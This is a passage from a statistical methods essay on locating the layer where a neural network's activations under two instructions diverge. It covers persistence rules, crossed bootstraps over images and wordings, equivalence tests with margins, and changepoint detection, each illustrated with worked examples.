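so the score has to exceed the threshold at five consecutive blocks.

The number five came from a test on synthetic data with a known onset. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues generated activations for 200 artificial proteins at 65 stages and added a pocket signal from a chosen stage on. The noise at each stage was either independent or partly inherited from the previous stage:

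$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_\ell$$

where $\eta_\ell$ is fresh noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring stages. The rules reported these onsets:

| Signal | True onset | 3 in a row, $\rho = 0$ | 3 in a row, $\rho = 0.9$ | 5 in a row, $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Strong, early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak | 20 | 22 | 1 | 20 |
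| None | None | None | None | None |

With a weak signal and correlated noise, the three-stage rule reported an onset 19 stages too early. The probe's scores stayed between 0.122 and 0.164, close to the threshold of 0.132, so noise could easily push three consecutive scores above it near the input.

This large error occurred in only one synthetic scenario. The five-stage rule found the correct onset there, but when Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled the proteins, the interval for the onset ran from stage 0 to stage 22 under both rules, so the data barely constrained the answer.

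The null trajectories from the real network are stronger evidence. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested each one against thresholds computed from the other 99 and counted how often a rule found an onset where there was none. They did this for four groups of proteins:

| Consecutive blocks required | False-positive rate across the four groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% |
| 2 | 22–32% |
| 3 | 12–17% |
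| 4 | 5–9% |
| 5 | 4–7% |
| 6 | 3–5% |
| 7 | 2–4% |

If the 48 blocks were independent, the single-block rule would have a false-positive rate of 91% and the three-block rule at most 0.6%. Correlation between blocks lowers the single-block rate somewhat but raises the three-block rate to at least 20 times the value calculated under independence. With 100 trajectories per group, a rate near 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so these data can't clearly distinguish a four-block requirement from a five-block one. The right number of blocks also depends on the network's depth and correlation, and each study can find its own by building null trajectories in the same way.

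These rates cover only the case in which no block carries a signal, so they demonstrate weak control. If a real signal starts at block 20, an early report can arise in two ways. Five consecutive blocks before block 20 may all pass by chance, which happens no more often than in a null trajectory, or about 5% of the time. Or a run may begin before block 20 and continue into the real signal. Any such run includes block 19, which passes by chance about 5% of the time. The total probability of an early report is therefore at most about 10%, twice the nominal rate. A longer persistence requirement reduces only the probability that a run occurs entirely before block 20.

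On the real data, the five-block rule could not distinguish the four groups. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had grouped the proteins by whether their family and their pocket resembled structures available before the network's training cutoff. They wanted to know whether information about unfamiliar pockets appeared at later blocks, but the score was above its threshold at all 48 blocks in every group, so the onset was always the first block. Comparing two instructions can easily give the same result, since the network's architecture often allows their activations to differ from the first attention layer on.

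They had planned a second measure for this case, the first block at which the score has made 90% of its total gain over the first block:

$$\ell_{90} = \min\big\{\ell : M_\ell \ge M_0 + 0.9\,(\max_{\ell'} M_{\ell'} - M_0)\big\}$$

In their main set of activations, $\ell_{90}$ was between 14 and 17 for three groups and 22 for unfamiliar pockets in familiar protein families. That group was also the latest in the two other sets they tried, but the order of the other three changed. They give no confidence intervals for these values, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

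This measure marks the layer by which most of an increase has happened, which can be many layers after it began. For this reason, Rousselet objects to using a fraction of the peak as an onset. The measure also depends on a single maximum, which may be noisy. If the gap between two instructions is 0.004 at the first layer and peaks at 0.044, $\ell_{90}$ is the first layer where the gap reaches 0.040. If noise raises the peak to 0.054, the target becomes 0.049, and the reported layer may move to the peak.

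## How uncertain is the layer, and do the earlier layers really agree?

A rule applied to one set of photographs returns one layer, such as layer 14, but another set might have given layer 9 or 20. The bootstrap estimates this variation without new data. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. For a divergence layer, it works as follows:

1. Draw photographs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
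2. Recompute the whole depth curve, keeping all layers of a photograph together.
3. Reapply the whole rule, including any permutation test, correction for multiple tests or persistence rule.
4. Record the layer, or record that the rule found none.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 at least 1,000 times.

Cichy and colleagues used this method for brain recordings. They resampled their 15 participants with replacement 1,000 times, repeated the full permutation and cluster analysis on each sample, and used the results to compute a 95% confidence interval for the onset.

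Step 3 has to apply the whole rule to each resample. Resampling only the gap at layer 14 would show how precisely the study measured that gap, but not how often another layer would have come first. Repeating the rule takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run again. With 200 photographs, 32 layers and the 126 distinct splits of ten wordings, the 806,400 gaps only have to be computed once, and each resample averages them with different weights.

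### Why an interval can mislead

The divergence layer is a whole number, and a tiny change in the depth curve can shift it by many layers. Suppose a rule picks the first layer with a gap above 0.010, a threshold we keep fixed for simplicity. The invented depth curve below has a bump at layer 9 and a lasting rise from layer 17. The standard error is the standard deviation of the gap across new samples.

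| Layer | Gap | Standard error | Share of resamples that return it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Almost none |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 69% |
| 10–16 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Almost none |
| 17 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 31% |

A 95% interval would run from layer 9 to layer 17, even though almost no resample returned a layer in between. The average, 11.5, falls where the gap is close to zero. The share of resamples that returned each layer is more informative, because it shows that the answer depends on whether the bump at layer 9 is large enough to count. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found an interval from stage 0 to stage 22 for a weak signal, but the interval alone doesn't show whether the resamples were spread evenly or bunched at the two ends.

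The 69% is an estimate of how often a new sample would give layer 9 if the population looked exactly like this sample, not the probability that the conditions really diverge there. If the population's gap at layer 9 were 0.009 instead of 0.011, only 31% of new samples would give layer 9.

An interval for a layer also has less theory behind it than an interval for a gap. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) expects a bootstrap that correctly estimates the variance of a mean to be reliable for smooth functions of means too. The first layer above a threshold is not a smooth function, since a change from 0.0099 to 0.0101 at layer 9 moves the answer by eight layers. A nominal 95% interval may therefore contain the right layer more often or less often than 95% of the time, and the only way to find out is to simulate depth curves with a known onset.

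The bootstrap also doesn't remove a rule's bias. In Rousselet's simulations, all the methods typically gave an onset later than the true one. The bootstrap applies the same rule to each resample, so the resampled estimates tend to be late too. He notes that the difference between the original estimate and the mean or median of the resampled estimates gives a rough estimate of the bias.

Some resamples may return no layer, and dropping them makes the result look too certain. If 300 of 1,000 resamples show no divergence and the other 700 all return layer 14, an interval based on those 700 contains only layer 14, although nearly a third of new samples might show no divergence. Reporting the 30% as a separate category is better. To include these resamples in an interval, one can treat "no divergence" as an extra layer after the last, which makes it the interval's upper end.

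Eye-movement researchers have similar methods. In *Estimating the divergence point*, Reingold and Sheridan (2014) use the bootstrap to estimate the earliest point at which response-time distributions under two conditions separate. Their modified versions did much better than the original procedure when statistical power was low. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* points out that a related method can estimate when an effect starts, but that establishing whether there is an effect requires a separate test.

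To compare two divergence layers, such as those of two models given the same photographs, one should compute the difference between them within each resample. Cichy and colleagues did this for the times of two peaks in brain activity and counted the times as different only if the interval for the difference excluded zero.

### Photographs that resemble one another

The bootstrap assumes that the units it draws are independent. If 200 photographs consist of ten from each of 20 stations, photographs from the same station probably have similar gaps. If those gaps have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the average gap is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times the estimate from resampling individual photographs, so the estimated standard error is too small by a factor of 2.3. Drawing whole stations with all their photographs avoids this. Frames from one video or crops of one image should likewise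 be drawn together. If each counting instruction shares a sentence frame with a lighting instruction, the two should also stay together in each draw.

### Resampling images and wordings together

A claim that also covers new wordings requires resampling them together with the photographs.

Rousselet resamples participants and then trials within each participant, which suits his data because each trial belongs to one participant. But the network receives every photograph with every wording, so the two factors are crossed. If a bootstrap sample leaves out "how many people are there?", that wording has to be left out for every photograph. The two-factor bootstrap therefore draws photographs and wordings separately, with each condition's wordings drawn from its own set, and uses every combination of the two.

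If a wording is drawn twice, the two copies should not count as different wordings, because the distance between them is zero, which lowers the within-condition distance and inflates the gap. With five wordings per condition, on average one within-condition pair in five consists of two copies. At layer P in the earlier example, where the between-condition distance was 0.040 and the within-condition distance 0.035, the copies would lower the within-condition distance to 0.028 and raise the gap from 0.005 to 0.012. Schütt and colleagues exclude such self-comparisons when they resample the stimuli of a dissimilarity matrix, because every model correctly predicts that a stimulus has zero distance from itself. For the same reason, photographs drawn twice would make the dissimilarity matrices of two conditions look too similar.

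Treating each run of the network as an independent observation would be a far worse mistake. Suppose a study measures something once for every combination of $N$ photographs and $K$ wordings. Let $U$ be the variance between photographs, $W$ the variance between wordings, and $E$ the variance specific to a combination. The variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{U}{N} + \frac{W}{K} + \frac{E}{NK}$$

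but resampling individual runs gives about $(U + W + E)/(NK)$. With 200 photographs, five wordings and all three variances equal to 1, the true value is 0.206 and the estimate 0.003, so the standard error is about eight times too small.

The two-factor bootstrap makes a smaller error in the opposite direction. A photograph's average over the wordings still contains some of the combination-specific variation, so resampling photographs alone estimates $U/N + E/(NK)$. Resampling wordings alone likewise estimates $W/K + E/(NK)$. Resampling both includes the last term in each of these parts and then adds it again for the combinations themselves:

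$$\frac{U}{N} + \frac{W}{K} + \frac{3E}{NK}$$

In the example above, this is 0.208 instead of 0.206, which hardly matters. But if $U$ and $W$ were close to zero, the standard error would be 1.7 times too large, because the variance would be three times too large. Owen derived the same factor of three for crossed data such as film ratings, where each customer can rate many films and each film can be rated by many customers. He also reports that McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for such data.

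Schütt and colleagues correct the estimate by combining three bootstraps. In their experiments the two factors are subjects and stimuli, which here become wordings and images. If $\hat\sigma^2_{w}$, $\hat\sigma^2_{i}$ and $\hat\sigma^2_{wi}$ are the variances from resampling wordings, images and both, then

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{w} + \hat\sigma^2_{i}) - \hat\sigma^2_{wi}$$

The combination-specific term appears four times in the first part and three times in the second, so one copy remains. With few wordings, one needs the exact version, because a bootstrap over $K$ items underestimates their variance by a factor of $(K-1)/K$:

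$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat\sigma^2_{w} + \frac{N}{N-1}\,\hat\sigma^2_{i} - \frac{KN}{(K-1)(N-1)}\,\big(\hat\sigma^2_{wi} - \hat\sigma^2_{w} - \hat\sigma^2_{i}\big)$$

Suppose a gap is measured with five wordings and 200 photographs, and its three bootstraps give variances of 0.64, 0.40 and 1.20 millionths. The short formula then gives a variance of 0.88 millionths, and the exact formula gives 1.00 millionths, or a standard error of 0.001. Schütt and colleagues also keep the result between the larger of the two one-factor variances and the plain two-factor variance, so that it can't be negative.

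They tested the correction on simulated brain recordings generated from the layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. For each setting, they created 100 datasets with new subjects and stimuli and compared the estimated standard deviation with the actual one. The corrected estimate was accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 stimuli, and the uncorrected estimate was too large. Recordings from mouse visual cortex gave similar results. Ignoring one of the factors was much worse. In another simulation, which drew the stimuli from a pool of 1,000, tests that treated only the subjects as a random sample had a false-positive rate of up to 60%.

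### What carries over to wordings and images

The argument for the factor of three applies to any two crossed factors, even when there are no brains or subjects. In a network that gives the same activations every time, $E$ contains no measurement noise and reflects only how much a wording's effect depends on the photograph. Studies with a third crossed factor, such as several trained networks, can resample that factor independently too. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) studies this extension.

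The validation doesn't cover a study with five wordings per instruction. Schütt and colleagues found that resampling subjects alone gave too many false positives when there were fewer than 20 subjects. For two factors, they recommend a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller sample size. With five wordings, a 90% interval then extends 2.13 standard errors on each side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.645.

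They also validated the method for the average accuracy of a model's predictions, whereas the gap compares wordings in pairs. This matters most at layers where the conditions agree. Suppose the true difference between the two means is zero, and the sample difference is $z$ in units of its standard error. The variance of $z^2$ is 2. A resample gives $(z + z^*)^2$, where $z^*$ is the variation added by resampling. For a given $z$, the variance of $(z + z^*)^2$ is $4z^2 + 2$, which is 6 on average. The bootstrap variance of the gap is therefore again about three times too large, for a reason the correction doesn't address. This makes the intervals too wide, so agreement is harder to demonstrate, but it shouldn't produce false claims of agreement.

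The correction gives a variance but no corrected resamples, so it can improve the standard error of the gap at each layer but not the distribution of divergence layers. That distribution has to come from the plain two-factor bootstrap, and Owen suggests that accepting a slightly too wide histogram may be better than trying to narrow it. A permutation test inside these resamples needs care because shuffling can separate copies of a wording that the original grouping keeps together. Keeping the thresholds from the original data avoids this problem but ignores their uncertainty.

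### Do the earlier layers agree?

The claim that the conditions first diverge at layer 14 also implies that they agree at layers 1 to 13. Failing to reject the null hypothesis at those layers doesn't show that they agree, because the study may have had too little data to detect a difference. Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all based this conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

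Rousselet points out a related error in reading an onset from a series of tests. Suppose layer 13 has a gap of 0.0015 and layer 14 a gap of 0.0019, both with a standard error of 0.001. The one-sided p-values are 0.067 and 0.029, so only layer 14 is significant. But the gaps differ by 0.0004. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of that difference is 0.00045, which is larger than the difference itself, so there is no good evidence that the gap changed between the two layers.

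No test can show that the gap is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that this would require measuring the entire population. A claim that the layers agree therefore has to mean that the gap is too small to matter. To make that claim, researchers need to choose a minimum-effect margin in advance, which is the smallest gap they will treat as a real divergence.

An equivalence test can then support the claim. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. One tests the null hypothesis that the true gap is at or below $-m$, and the other that it is at or above $m$, where $m$ is the margin. For a gap $G$ with standard error $SE$, both tests reject at the 0.05 level if

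$$\frac{G + m}{SE} \ge 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{G - m}{SE} \le -1.645$$

This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. The true gap can't be both above $m$ and below $-m$, so the chance of wrongly declaring agreement is still at most 5%.

Suppose the gap at a layer is 0.003 with a standard error of 0.001, and the margin is 0.010. The 90% interval is $0.003 \pm 1.645 \times 0.001$, or 0.0014 to 0.0046. The gap differs from zero but lies within the margin, so the two conditions agree at this layer for the study's purposes. Both conclusions still hold with the wider t-based interval for five wordings, 0.0009 to 0.0051.

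For squared Euclidean or cosine distance, the true gap can't be negative, so only the test against the upper limit matters. A signed measure, such as a difference in a classifier's score, needs tests against both the upper and lower limits.

Unlike an equivalence test, a minimum-effect test has the null hypothesis that the true gap is no larger than the margin $m$. It rejects that hypothesis if the whole 90% interval lies above $m$. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* planned both tests for a psychological experiment, using the equivalence test to show that two treatments had practically the same effect and the minimum-effect test to show that a difference was large enough to matter.

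*Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?* (Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs, 2020) develops a test of this kind for a whole curve. The null hypothesis is that the curve stays within a threshold of a reference, such as its starting value, throughout an interval. The test seems well suited to a gap that grows gradually with depth, where there may be no abrupt change to find. But it relies on approximations for long series, and most networks have only a few dozen layers.

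### How large should the margin be?

The best basis for a margin is a consequence that people care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale. The smallest important difference is 9 millimetres, because at that point patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". For a network, one could replace the activations under one instruction with a mixture of the activations under both, and find the smallest shift that changes the answer. The photographs used for this should be separate from those in the test, so that the test data do not determine the margin.

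Another natural basis for the margin is the within-condition distance. For example, the margin could be half the distance that rewording causes at the same layer. Because this margin is also an estimate, each resample should recompute it along with the gap.

Earlier measurements can also help set the margin. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures*, a study of the brain's response to heartbeats, took its margin from a meta-analysis, using the lowest confidence bound among the reported effects, which was 0.19 standard deviations. Researchers who repeat a published experiment can instead use the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, a proposal that Lakens describes. The original study could not have reliably detected a smaller effect.

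When there is no theoretical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect with the sample it can feasibly collect. With 100 people in each of two groups, an equivalence test has an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.41 standard deviations if there is no true difference. This works less well for networks because running another thousand photographs takes little effort, so the margin would depend on how long the researcher let the computer run rather than on anything about the network.

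For an 80% chance of demonstrating agreement when the true gap is zero, the margin must be at least 2.93 standard errors. A margin of 0.010 therefore requires a standard error of at most 0.0034, and a smaller one if the true gap is above zero. With a standard error of 0.007, the 90% interval would be wider than the range from −0.010 to 0.010, so no result could demonstrate agreement in both directions.

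The margin is sometimes partly arbitrary, like a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.95. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found no substantive basis for a margin and used a conventional 0.10 standard deviations. A convention like this is awkward across layers because the standard deviation changes with depth, so 0.10 standard deviations is a different absolute gap at each layer.

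The margin still has advantages over a similarity cutoff. It applies to the gap, which already takes rewording into account, and the test has a known error rate. A researcher who sets the margin before seeing the depth curve also can't adjust it to get a preferred layer. But the choice is a judgement that readers may disagree with. *Pivotal tests for relevant differences in the second order dynamics* (2020) recommends basing the threshold on the scientific problem or, if that is difficult, reporting a confidence interval for the size of the deviation or testing several thresholds at once. In the worked example, the interval from 0.0014 to 0.0046 implies agreement for any margin above 0.0046 and a difference for any margin below 0.0014, so readers can apply their own margin.

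### Agrees, differs or undecided

Each layer can receive one of three verdicts. It agrees if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin, differs if the whole interval lies above it, and is undecided if the interval includes the margin. Here are four consecutive layers from an invented study, with the first row taken from the worked example:

| Layer | Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Margin 0.005 | Margin 0.010 |
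|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0014 to 0.0046 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 13 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0037 to 0.0103 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 14 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.0087 to 0.0153 | Differs | Undecided |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.0131 to 0.0229 | Differs | Differs |

An ordinary test would find a nonzero difference at all four layers. If layers 1 to 11 also agree, then the conditions diverge at layer 13, 14 or 15 with a margin of 0.010, and at layer 13 or 14 with a margin of 0.005.

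Fixed-sequence testing can control the errors across layers. The study searches backward from the last layer for a difference, as before, and forward from layer 1 for agreement. Each search has at most a 5% chance of a false claim, so the chance of a false claim in either is at most 10%. Running each search at the 0.025 level, with 95% intervals, lowers that limit to 5% and changes none of the verdicts in the table.

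The layers between the two searches remain undecided.

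## Can changepoint detection find the layer directly?

The criteria so far test each layer separately and then infer the divergence layer from the results. Rousselet argues that such tests cannot establish an onset, however well they control their errors. He defines an onset as a sustained absence of an effect followed by its sustained presence, which makes it a property of the whole curve. Separate tests don't compare the part of the curve without the effect to the part with it, so the reader has to judge the pattern by eye.

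Changepoint detection fits a model in which the depth curve follows one pattern up to some layer and another after it, and picks the layer that gives the best fit.

### Splitting a curve into two levels

The simplest model has one constant level before the change and another after it. For a depth curve $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the cost of the stretch from layer $a$ to layer $b$ is its squared error around its own mean:

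$$C(a, b) = \sum_{l=a}^{b} (y_l - \bar y_{a:b})^2$$

The best split is the $k$ that minimizes $C(1, k) + C(k+1, L)$. Suppose a statistic at six layers takes the values 1, 1, 2, 6, 7, 7. Their mean is 4 and the squared error without a split is 44. The five possible splits give:

| Split after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 33.2 | 17 | 1.33 | 17 | 33.2 |

The best split comes after the third layer, so the new level starts at layer 4. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means on either side, a split reduces the error by

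$$\frac{k(L-k)}{L}\,(m_1 - m_2)^2$$

which here is $1.5 \times 5.33^2 = 42.67$. Multiplying the whole curve by a constant doesn't move the best split. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, because, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out, a weaker signal crosses a threshold later even if it starts at the same layer. A difference in strength between two models can then look like a difference in timing.

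The split shows that the level changed, but not that it was zero before. For example, the series 11, 11, 12, 16, 17, 17 splits at the same place even though it starts at 11. To call the change an onset in Rousselet's sense, one also needs an equivalence test showing that the level before the split lies within the minimum-effect margin.

### How many changes?

Adding a change never makes the fit worse, so the method needs a limit on the number of changes. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The researcher either fixes the number of changes in advance or adds a penalty $\beta$ to the total error for each change, so that a change is kept only if it reduces the error by more than $\beta$. In the six-layer example, any penalty between 0.67 and 42.67 gives exactly one change. A smaller penalty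 gives three, because separating the 2 from the 1s reduces the error by 0.67, as does separating the 6 from the 7s.

Binary segmentation is the quickest way to search. It finds the best single split, then looks for the best split within each part, and stops when no split reduces the error by more than the penalty. It can miss a difference that appears and then fades. For the series 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, the best single split reduces the error by only 8.33, whereas splitting on both sides of the 5s reduces it by 33.33. With a penalty of 10 per change, binary segmentation finds no changes, even though the two splits together reduce the error by more than their combined penalty of 20.

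An exact search avoids this by building up the answer layer by layer. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest penalized cost for the first $t$ layers, with $F(0) = -\beta$. Then

$$F(t) = \min_{s < t} \big[ F(s) + C(s+1, t) + \beta \big]$$

where $s$ is the position of the last change before $t$. PELT, the algorithm introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), speeds this up by dropping any $s$ for which $F(s) + C(s+1, t) \ge F(t)$, since it can never again be the best last change. The result is still exact. The speed matters for recordings with many thousands of points, but a 32-layer network has only 528 possible stretches of layers, so an exact search takes almost no time even without PELT's shortcut.

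The choice of penalty is harder. It has the same units as the squared error, so a value that works for one curve can be useless for another. If the noise is normal and independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, corresponds to a penalty of $2\sigma^2 \ln L$ per change, one $\sigma^2 \ln L$ for the new level and one for its position. For 32 layers that is $6.9\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is unknown, one can compare whole models instead. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) chooses between one and six line segments with

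$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SSE}}{n}\right) + q \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of points, SSE the squared error and $q$ the number of parameters, including the breakpoints. The lowest value wins, and rescaling the curve doesn't change which model that is.

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit, shows how much the results depend on these settings. It looked for changes in the monthly shares of 17 topics. PELT found none at any penalty from 5 to 50, but two methods that need the number of changes set in advance always returned that many dates, for every number from one to five. The study concludes that the topics drifted gradually. The PELT result is weak evidence for this if the shares were not rescaled first. In a 32-month series, moving a tenth of all posts from one topic to another at the midpoint would reduce the squared error by 0.16,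 so PELT could not detect it with a penalty of 5.

Rousselet also fixed the number of changes. He applied binary segmentation to the curve of squared t-values, looking for changes in mean and variance. He set the number to two because his simulated effect rose and then fell, and he took the first change as the onset. This method had the lowest average error of the six he compared, but he warns that it would produce a spurious onset if the conditions did not differ. He therefore suggests using the maximum statistic to establish that there is an effect, and only then using changepoint detection to locate it.

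### Steps and ramps

The gap between two instructions may well grow gradually, in which case a step model places the change too late. For example, the series 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 starts to rise at layer 4, but the best step starts at layer 6 and lowers the squared error from 42 to 8.2. The delay grows with the length of the rise. In a 32-layer network where the curve is flat through layer 10 and then rises by the same amount at each layer, the best step starts at layer 19, eight layers after the first increase.

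A broken-line model fits this shape better:

$$y_l = a + b \max(0,\, l - c)$$

The curve stays at $a$ until the bend at $c$ and then rises with slope $b$. For the nine-layer ramp, $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$ fit perfectly, so the first raised layer is 4. *Parameter Estimation and Inference in a Continuous Piecewise Linear Regression Model* (2025) develops a fast algorithm for models with many pieces or several input variables. For a single bend in a depth curve, one can fit an ordinary regression at each value of $c$ on a fine grid.

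The step and broken-line models have three parameters each, so BIC prefers whichever has the smaller error:

| Series | Step: error | Step: first changed layer | Broken line: error | Broken line: first changed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 6, 7, 7 | 1.33 | 4 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8.2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The wrong model is two layers off in both cases, early in one and late in the other.

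A bend is also far harder to locate than a step under the same amount of noise, because the curve has barely left its baseline just after the bend. Moving the bend at the start of the ramp from 3 to 2 or 4 and refitting the line adds at most 1.2 to the error, out of an original 42. Moving the step in the six-layer series by one layer adds 15.7, out of 44.

A step model can also give different layers for a distance and its square, or for t and t². For example, squaring the ramp gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, which moves the best-fitting step from layer 6 to layer 7.

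Some studies, such as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), subtract a straight line from the series before segmenting it, so that a steady drift isn't detected as a series of steps. This can put the changepoint in the wrong place when the curve is a ramp. In the nine-layer example, after subtracting the best-fitting line, the best-fitting step comes after layer 1, where the original curve is flat.

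### A real curve with 32 layers

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) gives a complete depth curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two conditions are Chinese and English versions of the same logic problems, and the curve is the mean cosine similarity between their activations. It starts at 0.582, climbs to 0.745 by layer 3 and 0.851 by layer 13, stays near 0.8 until layer 25 and falls to 0.357 at the last layer. Exact least-squares segmentation of the 32 published values gives these results:

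| Number of changes | Best positions | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.355 | −140.6 |
| 1 | After layer 30 | 0.144 | −162.6 |
| 2 | After layers 2 and 30 | 0.089 | −171.1 |
| 3 | After layers 2, 26 and 30 | 0.034 | −195.0 |

BIC keeps falling as steps are added, including a fourth. The similarity declines smoothly over the last eight layers, and a step model can only approximate a smooth decline with several steps. The lower BIC with four steps therefore doesn't show that the network has five distinct stages.

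The study instead places the boundary between its first two stages at the first inflection point, where the curve switches between bending upward and bending downward. The increases between the first four layers are 0.058, 0.105 and 0.027, so the curve bends upward at layer 2 and downward at layer 3, and the rule puts the boundary at layer 2. It gave the same layer for the vast majority of tasks and languages, which suggests that the early rise is a real feature of this model. But the rule has no error rate and tends to pick an early layer even in noise. On a straight line with independent normal noise, the bends at two neighbouring layers have opposite directions 73% of the time, so the first switch almost always comes within a few layers of the input.

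### Why depth is a hard case

A network has only a few dozen layers, and one can't add more measurements between layer 14 and layer 15. Truong and colleagues explain that guarantees for changepoint methods usually concern a change's relative position in a series that is sampled more and more finely. The error counted in data points generally does not shrink to zero, even in simple models. Sampling a brain recording more finely makes an error of three points matter less, but in a network three points are always three layers. More photographs and wordings reduce the noise at each layer, but they can't make a gradual change abrupt.

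The noise is also correlated between layers, which can create a convincing change where there is none. In the extreme case, the noise is a random walk, where each layer's noise is the previous layer's noise plus a new independent error. Splitting 32 layers at the midpoint, without looking at the data, would then remove half of the expected squared error, compared with about 3% for independent noise. Noise in a real depth curve probably lies somewhere between these extremes, because later layers can cancel part of the noise from earlier ones. Truong and colleagues note that the general results for piecewise linear models exclude noise that accumulates like a random walk. They also describe an autoregressive cost, in which each value depends on the ones before it, but a segment of a depth curve may have only a dozen layers from which to estimate that dependence.

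Noise that grows with depth can also make the detector report a false change at the last layer. Suppose the noise variance is 1 at the first 31 layers and 25 at the last. Giving the last layer its own segment then reduces the squared error by about 24 on average, far more than the BIC penalty of 6.9 for a variance of 1. Dividing the gap at each layer by its standard error removes most of this problem, as does requiring at least two or three layers per segment. But the division also changes the curve's shape. If the gap and its standard error grow at the same rate, their ratio is flat, and the detector will find no change even though the gap keeps growing.

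### Finding out how often the detector fires

All these problems affect the rate of false detections, and the most reliable way to learn that rate is to run the detector on curves that contain no difference between tasks. Wordings of a single instruction provide such curves:

1. Divide the wordings of the counting instruction into two groups and compute the gap between the groups at every layer, as if they were two conditions.
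2. Run the detector on this curve with the settings planned for the real comparison.
3. Repeat for every possible division, and then for the wordings of the lighting instruction.
4. Raise the penalty until the detector finds a change in no more than 5% of the curves.

Changepoint detection needs curves of the gap rather than the raw distance between two wordings. The effect of rewording changes with depth, so a raw distance curve can have a real changepoint that is unrelated to the task. The Chinese–English curve has no paraphrase baseline, so part of its shape might also appear between two English paraphrases.

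The number of wordings limits this check. Six wordings can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so two instructions give 20 null curves, and a single detection among them is a 5% false positive rate. Eight wordings per instruction give 70 curves. The groups are smaller than in the real comparison, which makes the gaps between them noisier, so the gaps should be divided by their standard errors before the same penalty is used.

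Shuffling all the wordings of both instructions gives more curves, but a real difference between the instructions then also affects them. With five wordings per instruction, there are 125 splits other than the original. In 25 of these, each group has four wordings of one instruction and one of the other, and the expected gap in squared distance is still 28% of the real one. A strong divergence would therefore appear in a fifth of the null curves, and a penalty high enough to suppress it there might also suppress weaker changes in the real curve.

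Calibration controls how often the detector reports a change when there is none, but it doesn't guarantee that a reported change is in the right place. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) uses a bootstrap to test whether a stretch contains any change and a differently weighted statistic to locate it, because the usual test statistic can have a flat peak when there are several changes.

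It also helps to see which changes remain at a higher penalty, and *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives a method for solving the problem over a range of penalties. The study of language model agents treats the boundaries that remain at its largest penalty as the strongest candidates, but would interpret one as a real transition only if a second kind of measurement changed at the same place.

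### Using every image, and bootstrapping the location

A detector can use the curves of all photographs jointly instead of their average. Then $y_l$ becomes a vector with one entry per photograph, and the cost sums the squared errors over all photographs, which must share a changepoint. This helps when the curves change in different directions. Suppose a signed score is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 for one photograph and 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1 for another. Their average is flat, but a joint split after layer 3 reduces the total squared error from 3 to 0.

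All the photographs share the same wordings, though, so with 200 photographs the joint cost can count one wording's odd effect 200 times. The null curves should therefore go through the same joint analysis.

Bootstrap intervals for a changepoint usually resample the points within each segment. *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection* (2025) resamples the values before and after the estimated change separately, then re-estimates the changepoint in each of 1,000 resampled series. *Identification of Emotionally Stressful Periods Through Tracking Changes in Statistical Features* (2025) does this with two series at once, resampling their values in pairs to preserve the dependence between them.

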